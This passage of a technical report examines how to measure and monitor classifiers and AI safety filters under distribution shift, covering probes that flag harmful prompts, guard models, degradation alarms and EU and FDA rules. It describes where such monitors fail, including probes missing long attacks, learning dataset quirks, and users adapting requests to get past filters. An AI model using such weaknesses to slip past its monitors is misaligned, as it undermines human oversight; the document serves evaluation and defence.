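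| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack, while its false positive rate halved. An operator who watched only the number of flags would have thought the probe had improved. The probe that used the highest scores instead flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, which any operator would notice. Each extra token gave it another chance to raise a false alarm, just as longer hospital stays gave the sepsis model more chances to do so.

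A probe that averages over short windows and then takes the highest average kept both error rates low, although Kramár and colleagues had trained it only on shorter prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive. No monitor was best on every kind of shift they tried. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts and 5 for misses. Because the weights apply to rates, the relative weight of a single miss and a single false alarm depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a percentage point of false positive rate means about 10,000 false alarms per million requests, while a percentage point of miss rate means one miss. At that prevalence,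 a miss counts about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, even though the weight on the false positive rate is ten times larger.

The false positive rate depends on the mix of harmless requests as well as their length. The ten-token probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach happened. If such questions grew from 1% to 20% of harmless traffic, the overall rate would rise from about 0.8% to 1.9%.

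### Leaving whole datasets out

A random split of the data hides these problems, as it did for malware. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the AI security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts and trained probes to tell the two apart. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then retrained the probe with one dataset left out each time and tested it on that dataset. The AUROC over all the left-out data was 0.912. Across four language models, the two methods differed by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

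This is probably because the probes partly learned to recognise the datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label those prompts correctly by recognising their source. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its activations with 96.6% accuracy. Official test sets did not reveal this problem, because they came from the same sources as the training data. On six datasets that have such test sets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the probe had not trained on that source. Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes did not eliminate the difference.

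A single average would also hide large differences between the left-out datasets. With Fomin's default settings, the probe correctly classified 43% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 71% in LLMail, a collection of attacks hidden in emails. Reading the activations at a slightly later token raised accuracy on HarmBench to 65% but lowered it on LLMail to 29%. A developer who chose the token using only one of these datasets would have made the probe much less accurate on the other.

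Guard models have similar trouble with new kinds of input. *UniGuard* (2026) tests them on formats and policies missing from its own model's training data, with unsafe content as the positive class. Compared with an existing guard model of the same size, the new model gained this much F1, out of 100:

| Test set | What was new | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench | The format of records of AI agents' actions | 56.6 |
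| PolicyGuardBench | The policy to enforce | 60.5 |
| DynaBench | The policy to enforce | 18.3 |

F1 cannot exceed 100, so the existing model scored at most 43 on ATBench and 39 on PolicyGuardBench. A rule that flags everything would score 67 on a balanced test set. Larger specialised models did well on the benchmarks closest to their purpose, but one that did well on PolicyGuardBench failed on ATBench.

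*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports results from a competition on classifying the safety of language model output. A classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the competition's test data. The team instead asked a general language model whether the user's request was harmful, checked separately whether the answer contained a refusal, and classified a case as unsafe only if the request was harmful and there was no refusal. This gave an F1 of 0.640. F1 rose to 0.660 when the team added more judgements from language models and classified a case as unsafe if any of them did. This rule can only increase the number of flags, so it can raise recall but can't lower the false positive rate. For a safety requirement, the team would have to report both recall and the false positive rate, because F1 does not show how much of one was traded for the other.

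Buyers of a commercial filter may not be able to make that trade. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares guard models by recall, false positive rate and F1 because many services, including Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, do not reveal their scores. Without scores, outsiders cannot set each filter's false positive rate to 1% and compare recall, so a filter with higher recall may simply have a lower threshold.

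### What a 73% loss means

Filters receive the same prompts as the models they protect, and those prompts change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models. They built 192 pairs of training and test data that differed in time, type of user or location. Their summary reports a "73% average loss" in performance, but this figure does not measure a fall in accuracy or recall.

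For each pair, Seegmiller and Preum trained one model on the older or different prompts and another on prompts from the same period, group or place as the test. Both models answered the same test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the first model lost. It doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were, so a model with a loss rate of 73% could have lost each time by a small margin.

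| What differed | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 88% | 1% |

The average combines very different results. Two equally good models would each have lost about 41% of the comparisons over time, with most of the rest being ties, so a loss rate of 44% is only a small disadvantage. It may be small partly because the two models in those tests shared much of their training data. The newer model learned from all the months up to the test, including those the older one had used.

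The measured change in prompts also did not reliably predict the loss. MAUVE scores the similarity between two sets of text from 0 to 1. Prompts from different types of user were slightly more similar (0.61) than prompts from different periods (0.54), yet the loss rate across user types was twice as high. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96. The study is good evidence that prompts change, but it did not test a filter, so it gives no estimate of how much recall a filter would lose.

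### Time to find a failure

When a filter rarely fails, a test on random samples may not show whether a change has improved it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had this problem when training a classifier to filter a language model's story continuations. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defined high-stakes reliability as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. The classifier was trained to reject any continuation in which a character was injured, which served as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

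The researchers set the threshold as strictly as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. On 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury, their first classifier missed two. It also rejected about 25% of the harmless continuations, and its precision was about 9%. The low precision did not matter much, because after a false alarm the system wrote another sentence. People who compared the filtered stories with unfiltered ones liked them about equally.

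Ziegler and colleagues trained further classifiers on failures that people had deliberately sought out. These classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries, so the random test could not distinguish them from the first classifier. Even two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.26%, three times the measured rate.

The researchers instead measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find an injury that the classifier missed.

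| | First classifier | After all the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Without a search tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With a search tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The extra training roughly doubled the time people needed to find a failure, an improvement that the random test could not detect. Searching can reveal rare failures because people look for them directly instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample. The search time also indicates how much effort a determined person would need. At 26 minutes per failure, ten people working a 40-hour week would still find more than 900 failures.

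This metric's weakness is that it depends on who searches and how. The contractors tended to find borderline cases, while the researchers, who searched differently with the same tool, found clearer injuries. More skilled testers or better tools would shorten the time even if the classifier stayed the same. The extra training examples also came from the same kinds of search as the test, so the classifier may have improved mainly on examples of that kind.

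A requirement can still include search time if the developer fixes the testers, tools and budget beforehand. Suppose testers find failures at a constant average rate. If they search for 300 hours and find none, the developer can be 95% confident that the average time to a failure is at least 100 hours for testers like them. The developer can't infer from this a failure rate for ordinary users, who are not searching for failures, or a safe limit for people with better methods.

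### When average recall is the wrong measure

Average recall is a poor measure when one miss could be catastrophic. If a system receives 100 harmful requests in a month and its filter has a recall of 0.99, the chance of at least one miss is 63%. With a recall of 0.999, it is still about 10%. Recall also gives the same weight to a missed minor request as to one that could cause a disaster. Separate limits on misses in the most serious categories would help, but these categories usually have the fewest examples.

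Unlike sepsis patients or No Entry signs, people who use a language model also change their behaviour in response to a filter. The filter can therefore cause a distribution shift, and the requests that become more common may be those it handles worst. Recall in use can then fall even if recall on a fixed collection of requests stays the same. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improved monitors did not significantly reduce the success of people who adapt their requests.

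Average recall is still worth measuring because two developers can compare filters on the same collection at the same false positive rate, and can cheaply repeat the test after every update. Search times cost more to measure and are less precise. Contractors who searched without the tool took an average of 44 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. Average recall can also rule out a filter quickly. If a monitor finds only 43% of cases when nobody is trying to avoid it, a developer doesn't need skilled testers to know it is unsuitable as the only safeguard.

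Fomin considers tests on datasets left out of training complementary to tests against people who adapt to the filter. Left-out datasets can reveal that a filter has learned the quirks of its training data and could fail as soon as ordinary users bring a new topic or format. If a developer chooses a threshold beforehand, then reports the filter's recall on each left-out dataset and its false positive rate on new harmless traffic, others can see where the filter fails and how many false alarms it would cause.

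## Alarms for unacceptable degradation in deployed models

A model can get worse after deployment, so its operator needs an alarm that sounds when performance drops by more than the degradation limit. Because true labels often arrive late or never, many monitoring tools only compare current inputs with older ones. These tools can raise false alarms when inputs change a lot without hurting performance, and they can miss drops in performance that happen when inputs hardly change.

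### Changed data and lost performance

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that labels microscope images of tissue as tumour or normal. Of the five hospitals in the WILDS tissue dataset, three with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and the other two each had a different scanner. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two hospitals, measured each batch's distance from the reference images, and divided it by the typical distance for a batch from the reference hospitals.

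| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | About 25 times normal | About 25 times normal |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times normal | About 270 times normal |
| Change in AUROC | About −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

Any alarm based on the inputs would have sounded at both hospitals. Yet the model became much worse at one and slightly better at the other, which had the larger Mahalanobis distance. These distances measure how much the images changed, but not whether the change made tumours harder to recognise.

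The same problem occurs with tables of customer data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a failed database join can empty a group of columns with little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating another column can do serious damage.

An alarm based only on the inputs can still be reasonable when the response causes little disruption. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated convoy in which cars switch to a simpler form of cruise control when a road-sign image differs too much from the training images, whether or not the model read the sign correctly. But if the response is to withdraw or retrain a diagnostic tool, the alarm should depend on the loss of performance.

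### A sequential test with a tolerance

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas introduced such an alarm in 2022. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe it and extend it. The operator first chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The source risk, R₀, is the expected loss under the original conditions. The running test risk is the average expected loss over all periods since deployment:

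running test risk = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t) / t

Neither risk is known exactly, so the test uses confidence bounds. With n₀ labelled cases from the original conditions, an upper bound on the source risk is

U₀ = measured source risk + √(ln(1/δ_S) / (2n₀))

The true source risk exceeds this bound with a probability of at most δ_S. The test also calculates a lower bound, L_t, on the running test risk, and the probability that this bound is ever too high is at most δ_T. The alarm sounds when

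L_t > U₀ + tolerance

If the true running risk never exceeds the true source risk by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. Both bounds err in the model's favour, so the absence of an alarm may mean that the model's performance is acceptable or that there are too few labels to tell.

For a recall requirement, the loss should be 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, averaged over real positives only. If it were averaged over all cases, at 1% prevalence, an increase in the miss rate from 10% to 20% would raise the risk only from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a fall in prevalence could hide that increase.

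The running average reacts slowly to a sudden failure. Suppose a model has a miss rate of 10% for 1,000 days, then 20%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the running average would take another 1,000 days to reach the 15% limit, even with perfect labels. Zhang and colleagues say they aim to detect persistent degradation, and that other tests measure the risk at each moment. An operator could restart the average every quarter, but would then have to divide the permitted false alarm probability among the quarters.

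### Why repeated looks need special bounds

An ordinary 95% bound is valid for one check of a sample whose size was fixed in advance. An operator who checks every month and acts on the first alarm has many chances to act on a false one. If each month's data have an independent 5% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46% after a year and 95% after five years. If the operator instead rechecks a single growing sample, the chance still keeps rising, but more slowly because the checks share data.

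One solution is to divide the permitted error by the number of planned looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use an anytime-valid bound, which holds at every time simultaneously with a probability of at least 1 − δ_T. The operator can check after every new label and stop whenever the alarm sounds. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the width of the bound depends on

V_t = Σ (new result − average of earlier results)²

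If the results are steady, V_t grows slowly and the bound is tighter, but at any given sample size it is still usually wider than a bound designed to be checked only once.

### How many labels a recall limit needs

Suppose a detector had a miss rate of 10% before deployment, the tolerance is five points, and the true miss rate is now 20%. The alarm should sound once the lower bound on the current miss rate exceeds 15%. For a single look at n labelled positives, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of

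measured miss rate − √(ln(20) / (2n))

If the measured rate is 20%, this bound reaches 15% when n is ln(20)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 600. At 1% prevalence, reviewers would have to label about 60,000 randomly chosen cases to find 600 positives. The number depends heavily on how far the miss rate exceeds the limit.

| Current miss rate | Labelled positives needed | Random cases at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
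| 17.5% | 2,400 | 240,000 |
| 20% | 600 | 60,000 |
| 25% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 30% | 67 | 6,700 |

Even with 600 positives, the alarm would sound only about half the time, because the measured miss rate is as likely to fall below 20% as above it. For a 90% chance of an alarm, the operator needs about 1,200 positives. Checking weekly for a year, with the 5% error divided equally among the checks, would raise the original 600 to about 1,400.

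The calculation also treats the baseline as known. If the developer measured it on only 1,000 positives, a 95% upper bound on the baseline would be 3.9 points higher than the measured rate. The current lower bound would then have to exceed 18.9%, which would require about 11,700 current positives. With 10,000 baseline positives, about 1,050 current positives would be enough. Labels are usually easier to collect before deployment, so a developer planning such an alarm should measure the baseline on many positives then.

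As with the aircraft sign detector, Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary. A binomial test, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, would need only about 140 positives for an even chance of an alarm, or 480 for a 90% chance. Finding that many positives would still mean labelling 14,000 to 48,000 random cases.

### Why reviewing alerts doesn't measure recall

Labeling only the cases that the model flagged takes much less work, but it doesn't measure recall. Suppose a model flags 2,000 of 100,000 cases, and reviewers find that 900 are real. Its precision is 45%. If the other 98,000 cases contain 100 positives, recall is 90%, but if they contain 600, recall is 60%. Even reviewing every flagged case would not show which recall is correct.

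The operator therefore has to label some unflagged cases too. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain, on average, one miss if recall were 90%, about two if it were 80%, and six if it were 60%. With a sample of this size, the operator could detect a very large loss of recall but could not reliably detect a fall to 80%.

Reviewers can label fewer cases by sampling more heavily from those that score just below the decision threshold, then weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. This works well if most misses are near the threshold, but helps little if the model gives them very low scores, as it might for a new kind of malware.

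Some misses come to light later without a review. Leest and colleagues give the example of fraud, which a customer may report or a chargeback may reveal. But a recall figure based on these cases leaves out fraud that nobody notices.

### Adding unlabelled data

Zhang and colleagues propose prediction-powered risk monitoring to reduce the number of labels needed. A second model, the judge, supplies labels for a large number of unlabelled cases. A small sample with true labels then corrects for the judge's mistakes:

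estimated risk = η × judged risk on unlabelled cases + true risk on labelled cases − η × judged risk on labelled cases

Here η controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose η is 1 and the judge's labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, the true error rate is 18%, but the judge's labels imply 13%. That is five points too low, so we add five points to the 12% and get a corrected estimate of 17%.

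If the judge is usually right, the difference between its verdict and the truth is zero for most cases and varies little between samples. This makes the estimate less noisy than one from the labelled cases alone, so the alarm can sound earlier. A poor judge can delay the alarm, but the limit on false alarms still holds, so Zhang and colleagues say this guarantee requires no assumptions about the judge.

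The method assumes that, in each period, the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. It also needs at least one true label per period, and the operator must set η using only earlier data. If a hospital labels only patients whom doctors chose to test, the correction applies to those patients and may be wrong for everyone else.

Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. In one, they monitored an image classifier as noise increased. In the other, they monitored a language model that received harder questions from step 200.

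| Task | Limit exceeded | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Question answering | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The unlabelled data saved 30 to 40 labels. A comparison method that used no labels never raised an alarm in the image test. In the question-answering test, better judges gave earlier alarms. When η was adjusted automatically, the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest judge. With η fixed at 1, the alarm came at about step 528 with the weakest judge, barely sooner than with labels alone.

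Part of the delay came from the running average, which took 80 steps to exceed the limit after the harder questions began. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter setting would have delayed the alarms further. Both tests measured errors over all cases, while an operator monitoring recall would get one labelled positive every 100 steps on average, given one random label per step and a prevalence of 1%.

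### Reweighting old cases

An operator without current labels can try to estimate performance from old labels by importance weighting, which gives more weight to old cases that resemble the current data. For example, suppose a model is wrong on 5% of daytime photographs and 20% of night photographs. If the share of night photographs rises from 20% to 60%, the estimated error rate rises from 8% to 14%.

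This works if the relation between inputs and true labels has not changed and the old data include enough examples of every kind of case that now occurs. Leest and colleagues show that a data fault can break the first condition. Their model predicts which users of a music service will stop subscribing. In one scenario, users really became less active, and in another, a failed database join recorded zero activity for half of the users. The results below show the average error in the estimated F1.

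| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

After the join failed, importance weighting treated active users with missing data like past inactive users, who had often left. Optimal transport matches current cases to old ones and keeps the old labels. This approach suits faulty records but fails when users' behaviour changes.

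Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes on old, labelled data. They introduce the same fault into the old records, then reweight those records using variables that the fault did not affect. In tests on the music service with out-of-date activity records, their method's average error in estimating F1 was 0.085, compared with 0.170 for importance weighting and 0.114 for assuming no change. However, they had simulated the faults and used their knowledge of which ones had occurred to make these estimates.

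In a separate twelve-week example, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop came as the share of users who left nearly doubled from the week before, and the simulated faults had not caused it. An operator who relied on the estimate would not have known about the drop until the labels arrived 37 days later.

### Using the model's confidence

Other methods estimate performance from the model's own scores. Average thresholded confidence uses labelled data to find a confidence threshold where the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If accuracy is 90% and 90% of the labelled cases have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 80% of new cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

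The method assumes that the relation between confidence and correctness stays the same, and concept shift breaks this assumption. In the earlier example of X-rays that radiologists have labeled differently since COVID-19, an older pneumonia model would be just as confident as before, so its estimated accuracy would not change even though some of its answers were now wrong.

Guan and Zhou used a simpler indicator, the average distance of the predicted probabilities from 0.5, doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the tissue model got worse and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. This is encouraging, but the 40 batches came from only two hospitals, so they provide little evidence about how the indicator would behave at a third hospital.

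Estimating recall this way is especially difficult when positives are rare. If the scores are calibrated, the expected number of misses is the sum of the scores of all unflagged cases. Suppose 98,000 unflagged cases have an average score of 0.1%, which implies 98 misses. With 900 true positives, estimated recall is 90%. But if 0.3% of the unflagged cases are actually positive, there are 294 misses and recall is 75%. A calibration error of 0.2 percentage points would therefore leave a 15-point loss of recall undetected.

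### Disagreement between models

A third approach is to look for inputs on which plausible models give different answers. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which trains a network whose last layer produces a range of possible outputs. For each batch, D3M draws many sets of predictions from that range and records the highest rate of disagreement with the network's average prediction. The developer repeats this on familiar batches to learn what rates are normal. The alarm sounds when the rate for a new batch exceeds, for example, the 90th percentile of the rates for familiar batches.

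Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where models were known to get worse. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm at different batch sizes.

| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Second CIFAR-10 test set | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. D3M also raised few alarms when a model predicting deaths had not become noticeably worse on later hospital records.

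The method assumes that the alternative predictions disagree more where the model is wrong. D3M computes them all from the same features and varies only the last layer. If those features include a misleading clue, such as a scanner mark that used to indicate cancer, the alternatives may all agree on the wrong answer because of it. Concept shift is also a problem, because the disagreement depends on the inputs and stays the same when only the correct labels change.

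*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) adapted the idea to prior-fitted networks, which are pretrained to classify new tables of data from a few examples. Its monitor, CALD, briefly retrains part of the network to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some familiar, labelled cases. These goals conflict when the batch is familiar, so if the network easily achieves both, the batch is probably unfamiliar and CALD raises an alarm.

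Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tested the monitor CALD with two networks. With one of them, CALD detected six of seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and the seventh 71% of the time. It also raised an alarm every time on two of seven shifts that they classed as harmless, in data on bank marketing and diabetes patients. CALD can react to large changes among cases that the network still classifies correctly. The researchers state that concept shift, engineering errors and pure changes in prevalence are outside its scope.

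### Who chooses the tolerance

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. This threshold came from a Hoeffding bound for 1,280 cases, so it reflects how much loss their sample could detect, not how much is acceptable. With four times as many cases, the threshold would have been 2.4 points, four of the seven "harmless" shifts would have counted as harmful, and the alarms on the bank data would have been correct.

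The operator of a sequential test must still decide how much degradation to tolerate. The test limits false alarms for whatever tolerance the operator enters, and its guarantee is as valid for 20 points as for two. Zhang and colleagues leave the tolerance to the user. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define degradation as a fall in a performance measure beyond a "predefined" threshold, but do not say who should define it or how.

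The tolerance should be based on the harm the extra errors would cause. For a hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients a year, a five-point rise in the miss rate means 50 more missed patients. For the aircraft sign detector, the same rise would lower recall to 0.85 and make the failure probability more than three times the safety objective, even if misses were independent. If the baseline miss rate is 2%, a five-point rise more than triples the number of misses.

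Whether an alarm catches degradation also depends on the metric it tracks. Guan, Bates and Zhou describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury whose ability to rank patients stayed stable over nine years while their calibration got worse. An alarm on AUROC, which measures only ranking, would have missed the decline in calibration at any reasonable tolerance.

If the highest acceptable miss rate is 15%, the alarm's tolerance should probably be less than five points above a 10% baseline. With a tolerance of two points, detecting a rise to 20% would take about 230 labelled positives in the Hoeffding example instead of 600. The alarm would also go off for real but acceptable increases in the miss rate, which may be worthwhile if it leads to an investigation and not an immediate shutdown.

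Where a miss could be fatal, the operator can require evidence that the miss rate is acceptable, rather than evidence that it is not, and let the system run unsupervised only while an upper bound on that rate is below 15%. If the true rate were still 10%, establishing that bound would take about 600 labeled positives, and people would have to check the system's work until then. A shortage of labels would then restrict the system's use instead of preventing an alarm.

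Developers pay for retraining, but patients or road users bear most of the harm from misses, so developers should not set the tolerance alone. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues suggest that a hospital's data stewards or model governance committee could review alerts. That committee could also set the tolerance before deployment and record how many extra misses that tolerance allows, unless a regulator has already written a limit into the product's approval.

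## What regulators ask for

Regulators rarely set a minimum recall themselves. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to declare how accurate their systems are, but lets them choose the level. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews minimums that manufacturers propose. The US road safety regulator tests whether the whole car stops in time, and has no separate requirement for the detector.

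### The AI Act's "appropriate" accuracy

The Act's main duties cover high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in products such as medical devices. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It specifies no number or metric. Under *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

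In practice the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, chooses the metric and the level and declares both in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule on out-of-distribution data. For a tumour detector, those circumstances would include a type of scanner on which it finds fewer tumours. However, the Act doesn't explicitly require the provider to state how much recall would drop. Nor does it define "consistently", so it is unclear whether a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.85 would be a breach.

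A provider can use this freedom to make a system look good. A seller of Epic's sepsis model, for example, could declare its AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth and leave out its precision, which was only 20% at 60% recall.

Often no outsider checks the choice before the system goes on sale. Of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need an assessment by an outside body, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A company that sells a hiring tool does its own assessment, although authorities can investigate later.

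### What the standards add so far

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into engineering practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard after publication. If the Commission then lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

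EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act, came out in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, the subject of Article 17. It helps companies organise and document their work, but it is not a standard for measuring accuracy.

The accuracy standard is further behind. In February 2026, accuracy and robustness shared one draft, which the drafting committee was about to send to the Commission before a public enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, now lists accuracy and robustness as separate projects, parts 4 and 5 of its *AI trustworthiness framework*, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. The committee may have divided the existing draft, but neither part is ready to use.

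StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the accuracy draft provides terminology, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. A single minimum recall is unlikely to suit both a hiring tool and a tumour detector, so the standard will probably cover how to choose and report metrics instead of setting limits. More specific standards for evaluating computer vision and measuring classifier performance were also still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).

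CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to speed up development, the standards bodies can skip the final vote on a standard if its public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so the first accuracy standard could come into use with known problems.

### When the duties apply

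The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them, partly because the standards were late.

| System | New start date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union moved machinery to separate rules, which must offer consistent protection by August 2028. Aviation regulators have to take the Act's requirements into account in their own rules, so EASA's work on failure probabilities remains the more direct guide for aircraft.

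Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Distribution shift can lower a model's recall without any change to its design, so a hiring tool first sold in 2027 could get steadily worse at assessing new kinds of applicant and still be outside Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

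Providers of systems covered by the Act also need a plan for monitoring performance after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, with a voluntary template. The Commission could ask for statistical alarms with a stated tolerance in this guidance, but the amending regulation does not require that.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains the model in a medical device normally needs the FDA's permission again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make those changes without applying again.

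The FDA's 2024 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol includes acceptance criteria, the results that a new version must achieve before release. The manufacturer records any failure to meet them.

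A company that plans to retrain a tumour detector for a new scanner could require the retrained model to reach a sensitivity (recall) of at least 0.90 and a specificity of at least 0.85 on images from the new scanner, with at most a small loss of either on images from the old one. The company would also have to specify the decision threshold and the test population. The FDA does not prescribe these numbers for all devices, but it can reject a plan whose criteria are too weak.

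A second document, the FDA's January 2025 draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of a device. It recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and for relevant patient groups, and discusses monitoring after sale. Both documents are guidance, so a manufacturer can propose another way to meet the law.

### A device with public targets

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's review. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the targets set before the trial were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

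| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 173 of 198 (87.4%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |

Measured sensitivity and specificity both exceeded their targets, but the evidence is stronger for specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true value could be below 85%. A manufacturer needs a better device or more patients if the lower end of the interval, and not just the measured value, has to meet the limit. Acceptance criteria therefore need to specify which value must meet it.

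Precision targets would have suited this device less well because precision depends on prevalence. Precision was 73% in these results, where about 24% of people had the disease, but the same error rates would give 48% in a clinic where 10% have it. Sensitivity and specificity could still change in a clinic with milder cases or a different camera.

The results also exclude the roughly 4% of participants whose photographs the system could not grade. A sensitivity requirement needs a rule for such cases, as it does for sepsis patients whom the Epic model could not score in time. With IDx-DR, a clinic can refer patients whose photographs cannot be graded to a specialist.

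### Showing that a new version is not much worse

A manufacturer that updates a device often wants to show that the new version is about as good as the old one. A common mistake is to test both and treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as evidence of this, even though small tests often miss real differences. With 100 positive cases in each test set, for example, sensitivity could fall from 0.90 to 0.82 without the difference being significant at the usual 5% level.

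A non-inferiority test avoids the problem by requiring evidence that any loss is small. The manufacturer sets a margin, the largest loss it will accept. The new version passes only if a confidence interval for the change in sensitivity excludes losses as large as the margin. With a margin of five points and 100 positives in each set, a version with the same measured sensitivity as the old one would fail, because the interval would extend to a loss of about eight points.

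The number of positives needed in each of two independent test sets is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × s(1 − s) / margin²

where s is the sensitivity of both versions. The value 1.96 limits to 2.5% the chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin. The value 0.84 gives an equally good version an 80% chance of passing. If s is 0.90 and the margin is 0.05, n is about 565.

| Margin | Positives in each test set | Cases in each set at 1% prevalence |
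|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 140 | 14,000 |
| 5 points | 565 | 56,500 |
| 2 points | 3,530 | 353,000 |
| 1 point | 14,100 | 1,410,000 |

With 565 positives in each set, a new version that scored 0.89 against 0.90 would pass, since the interval would reach a loss of only 4.6 points. One that scored 0.88 would fail, because the interval would reach 5.6 points.

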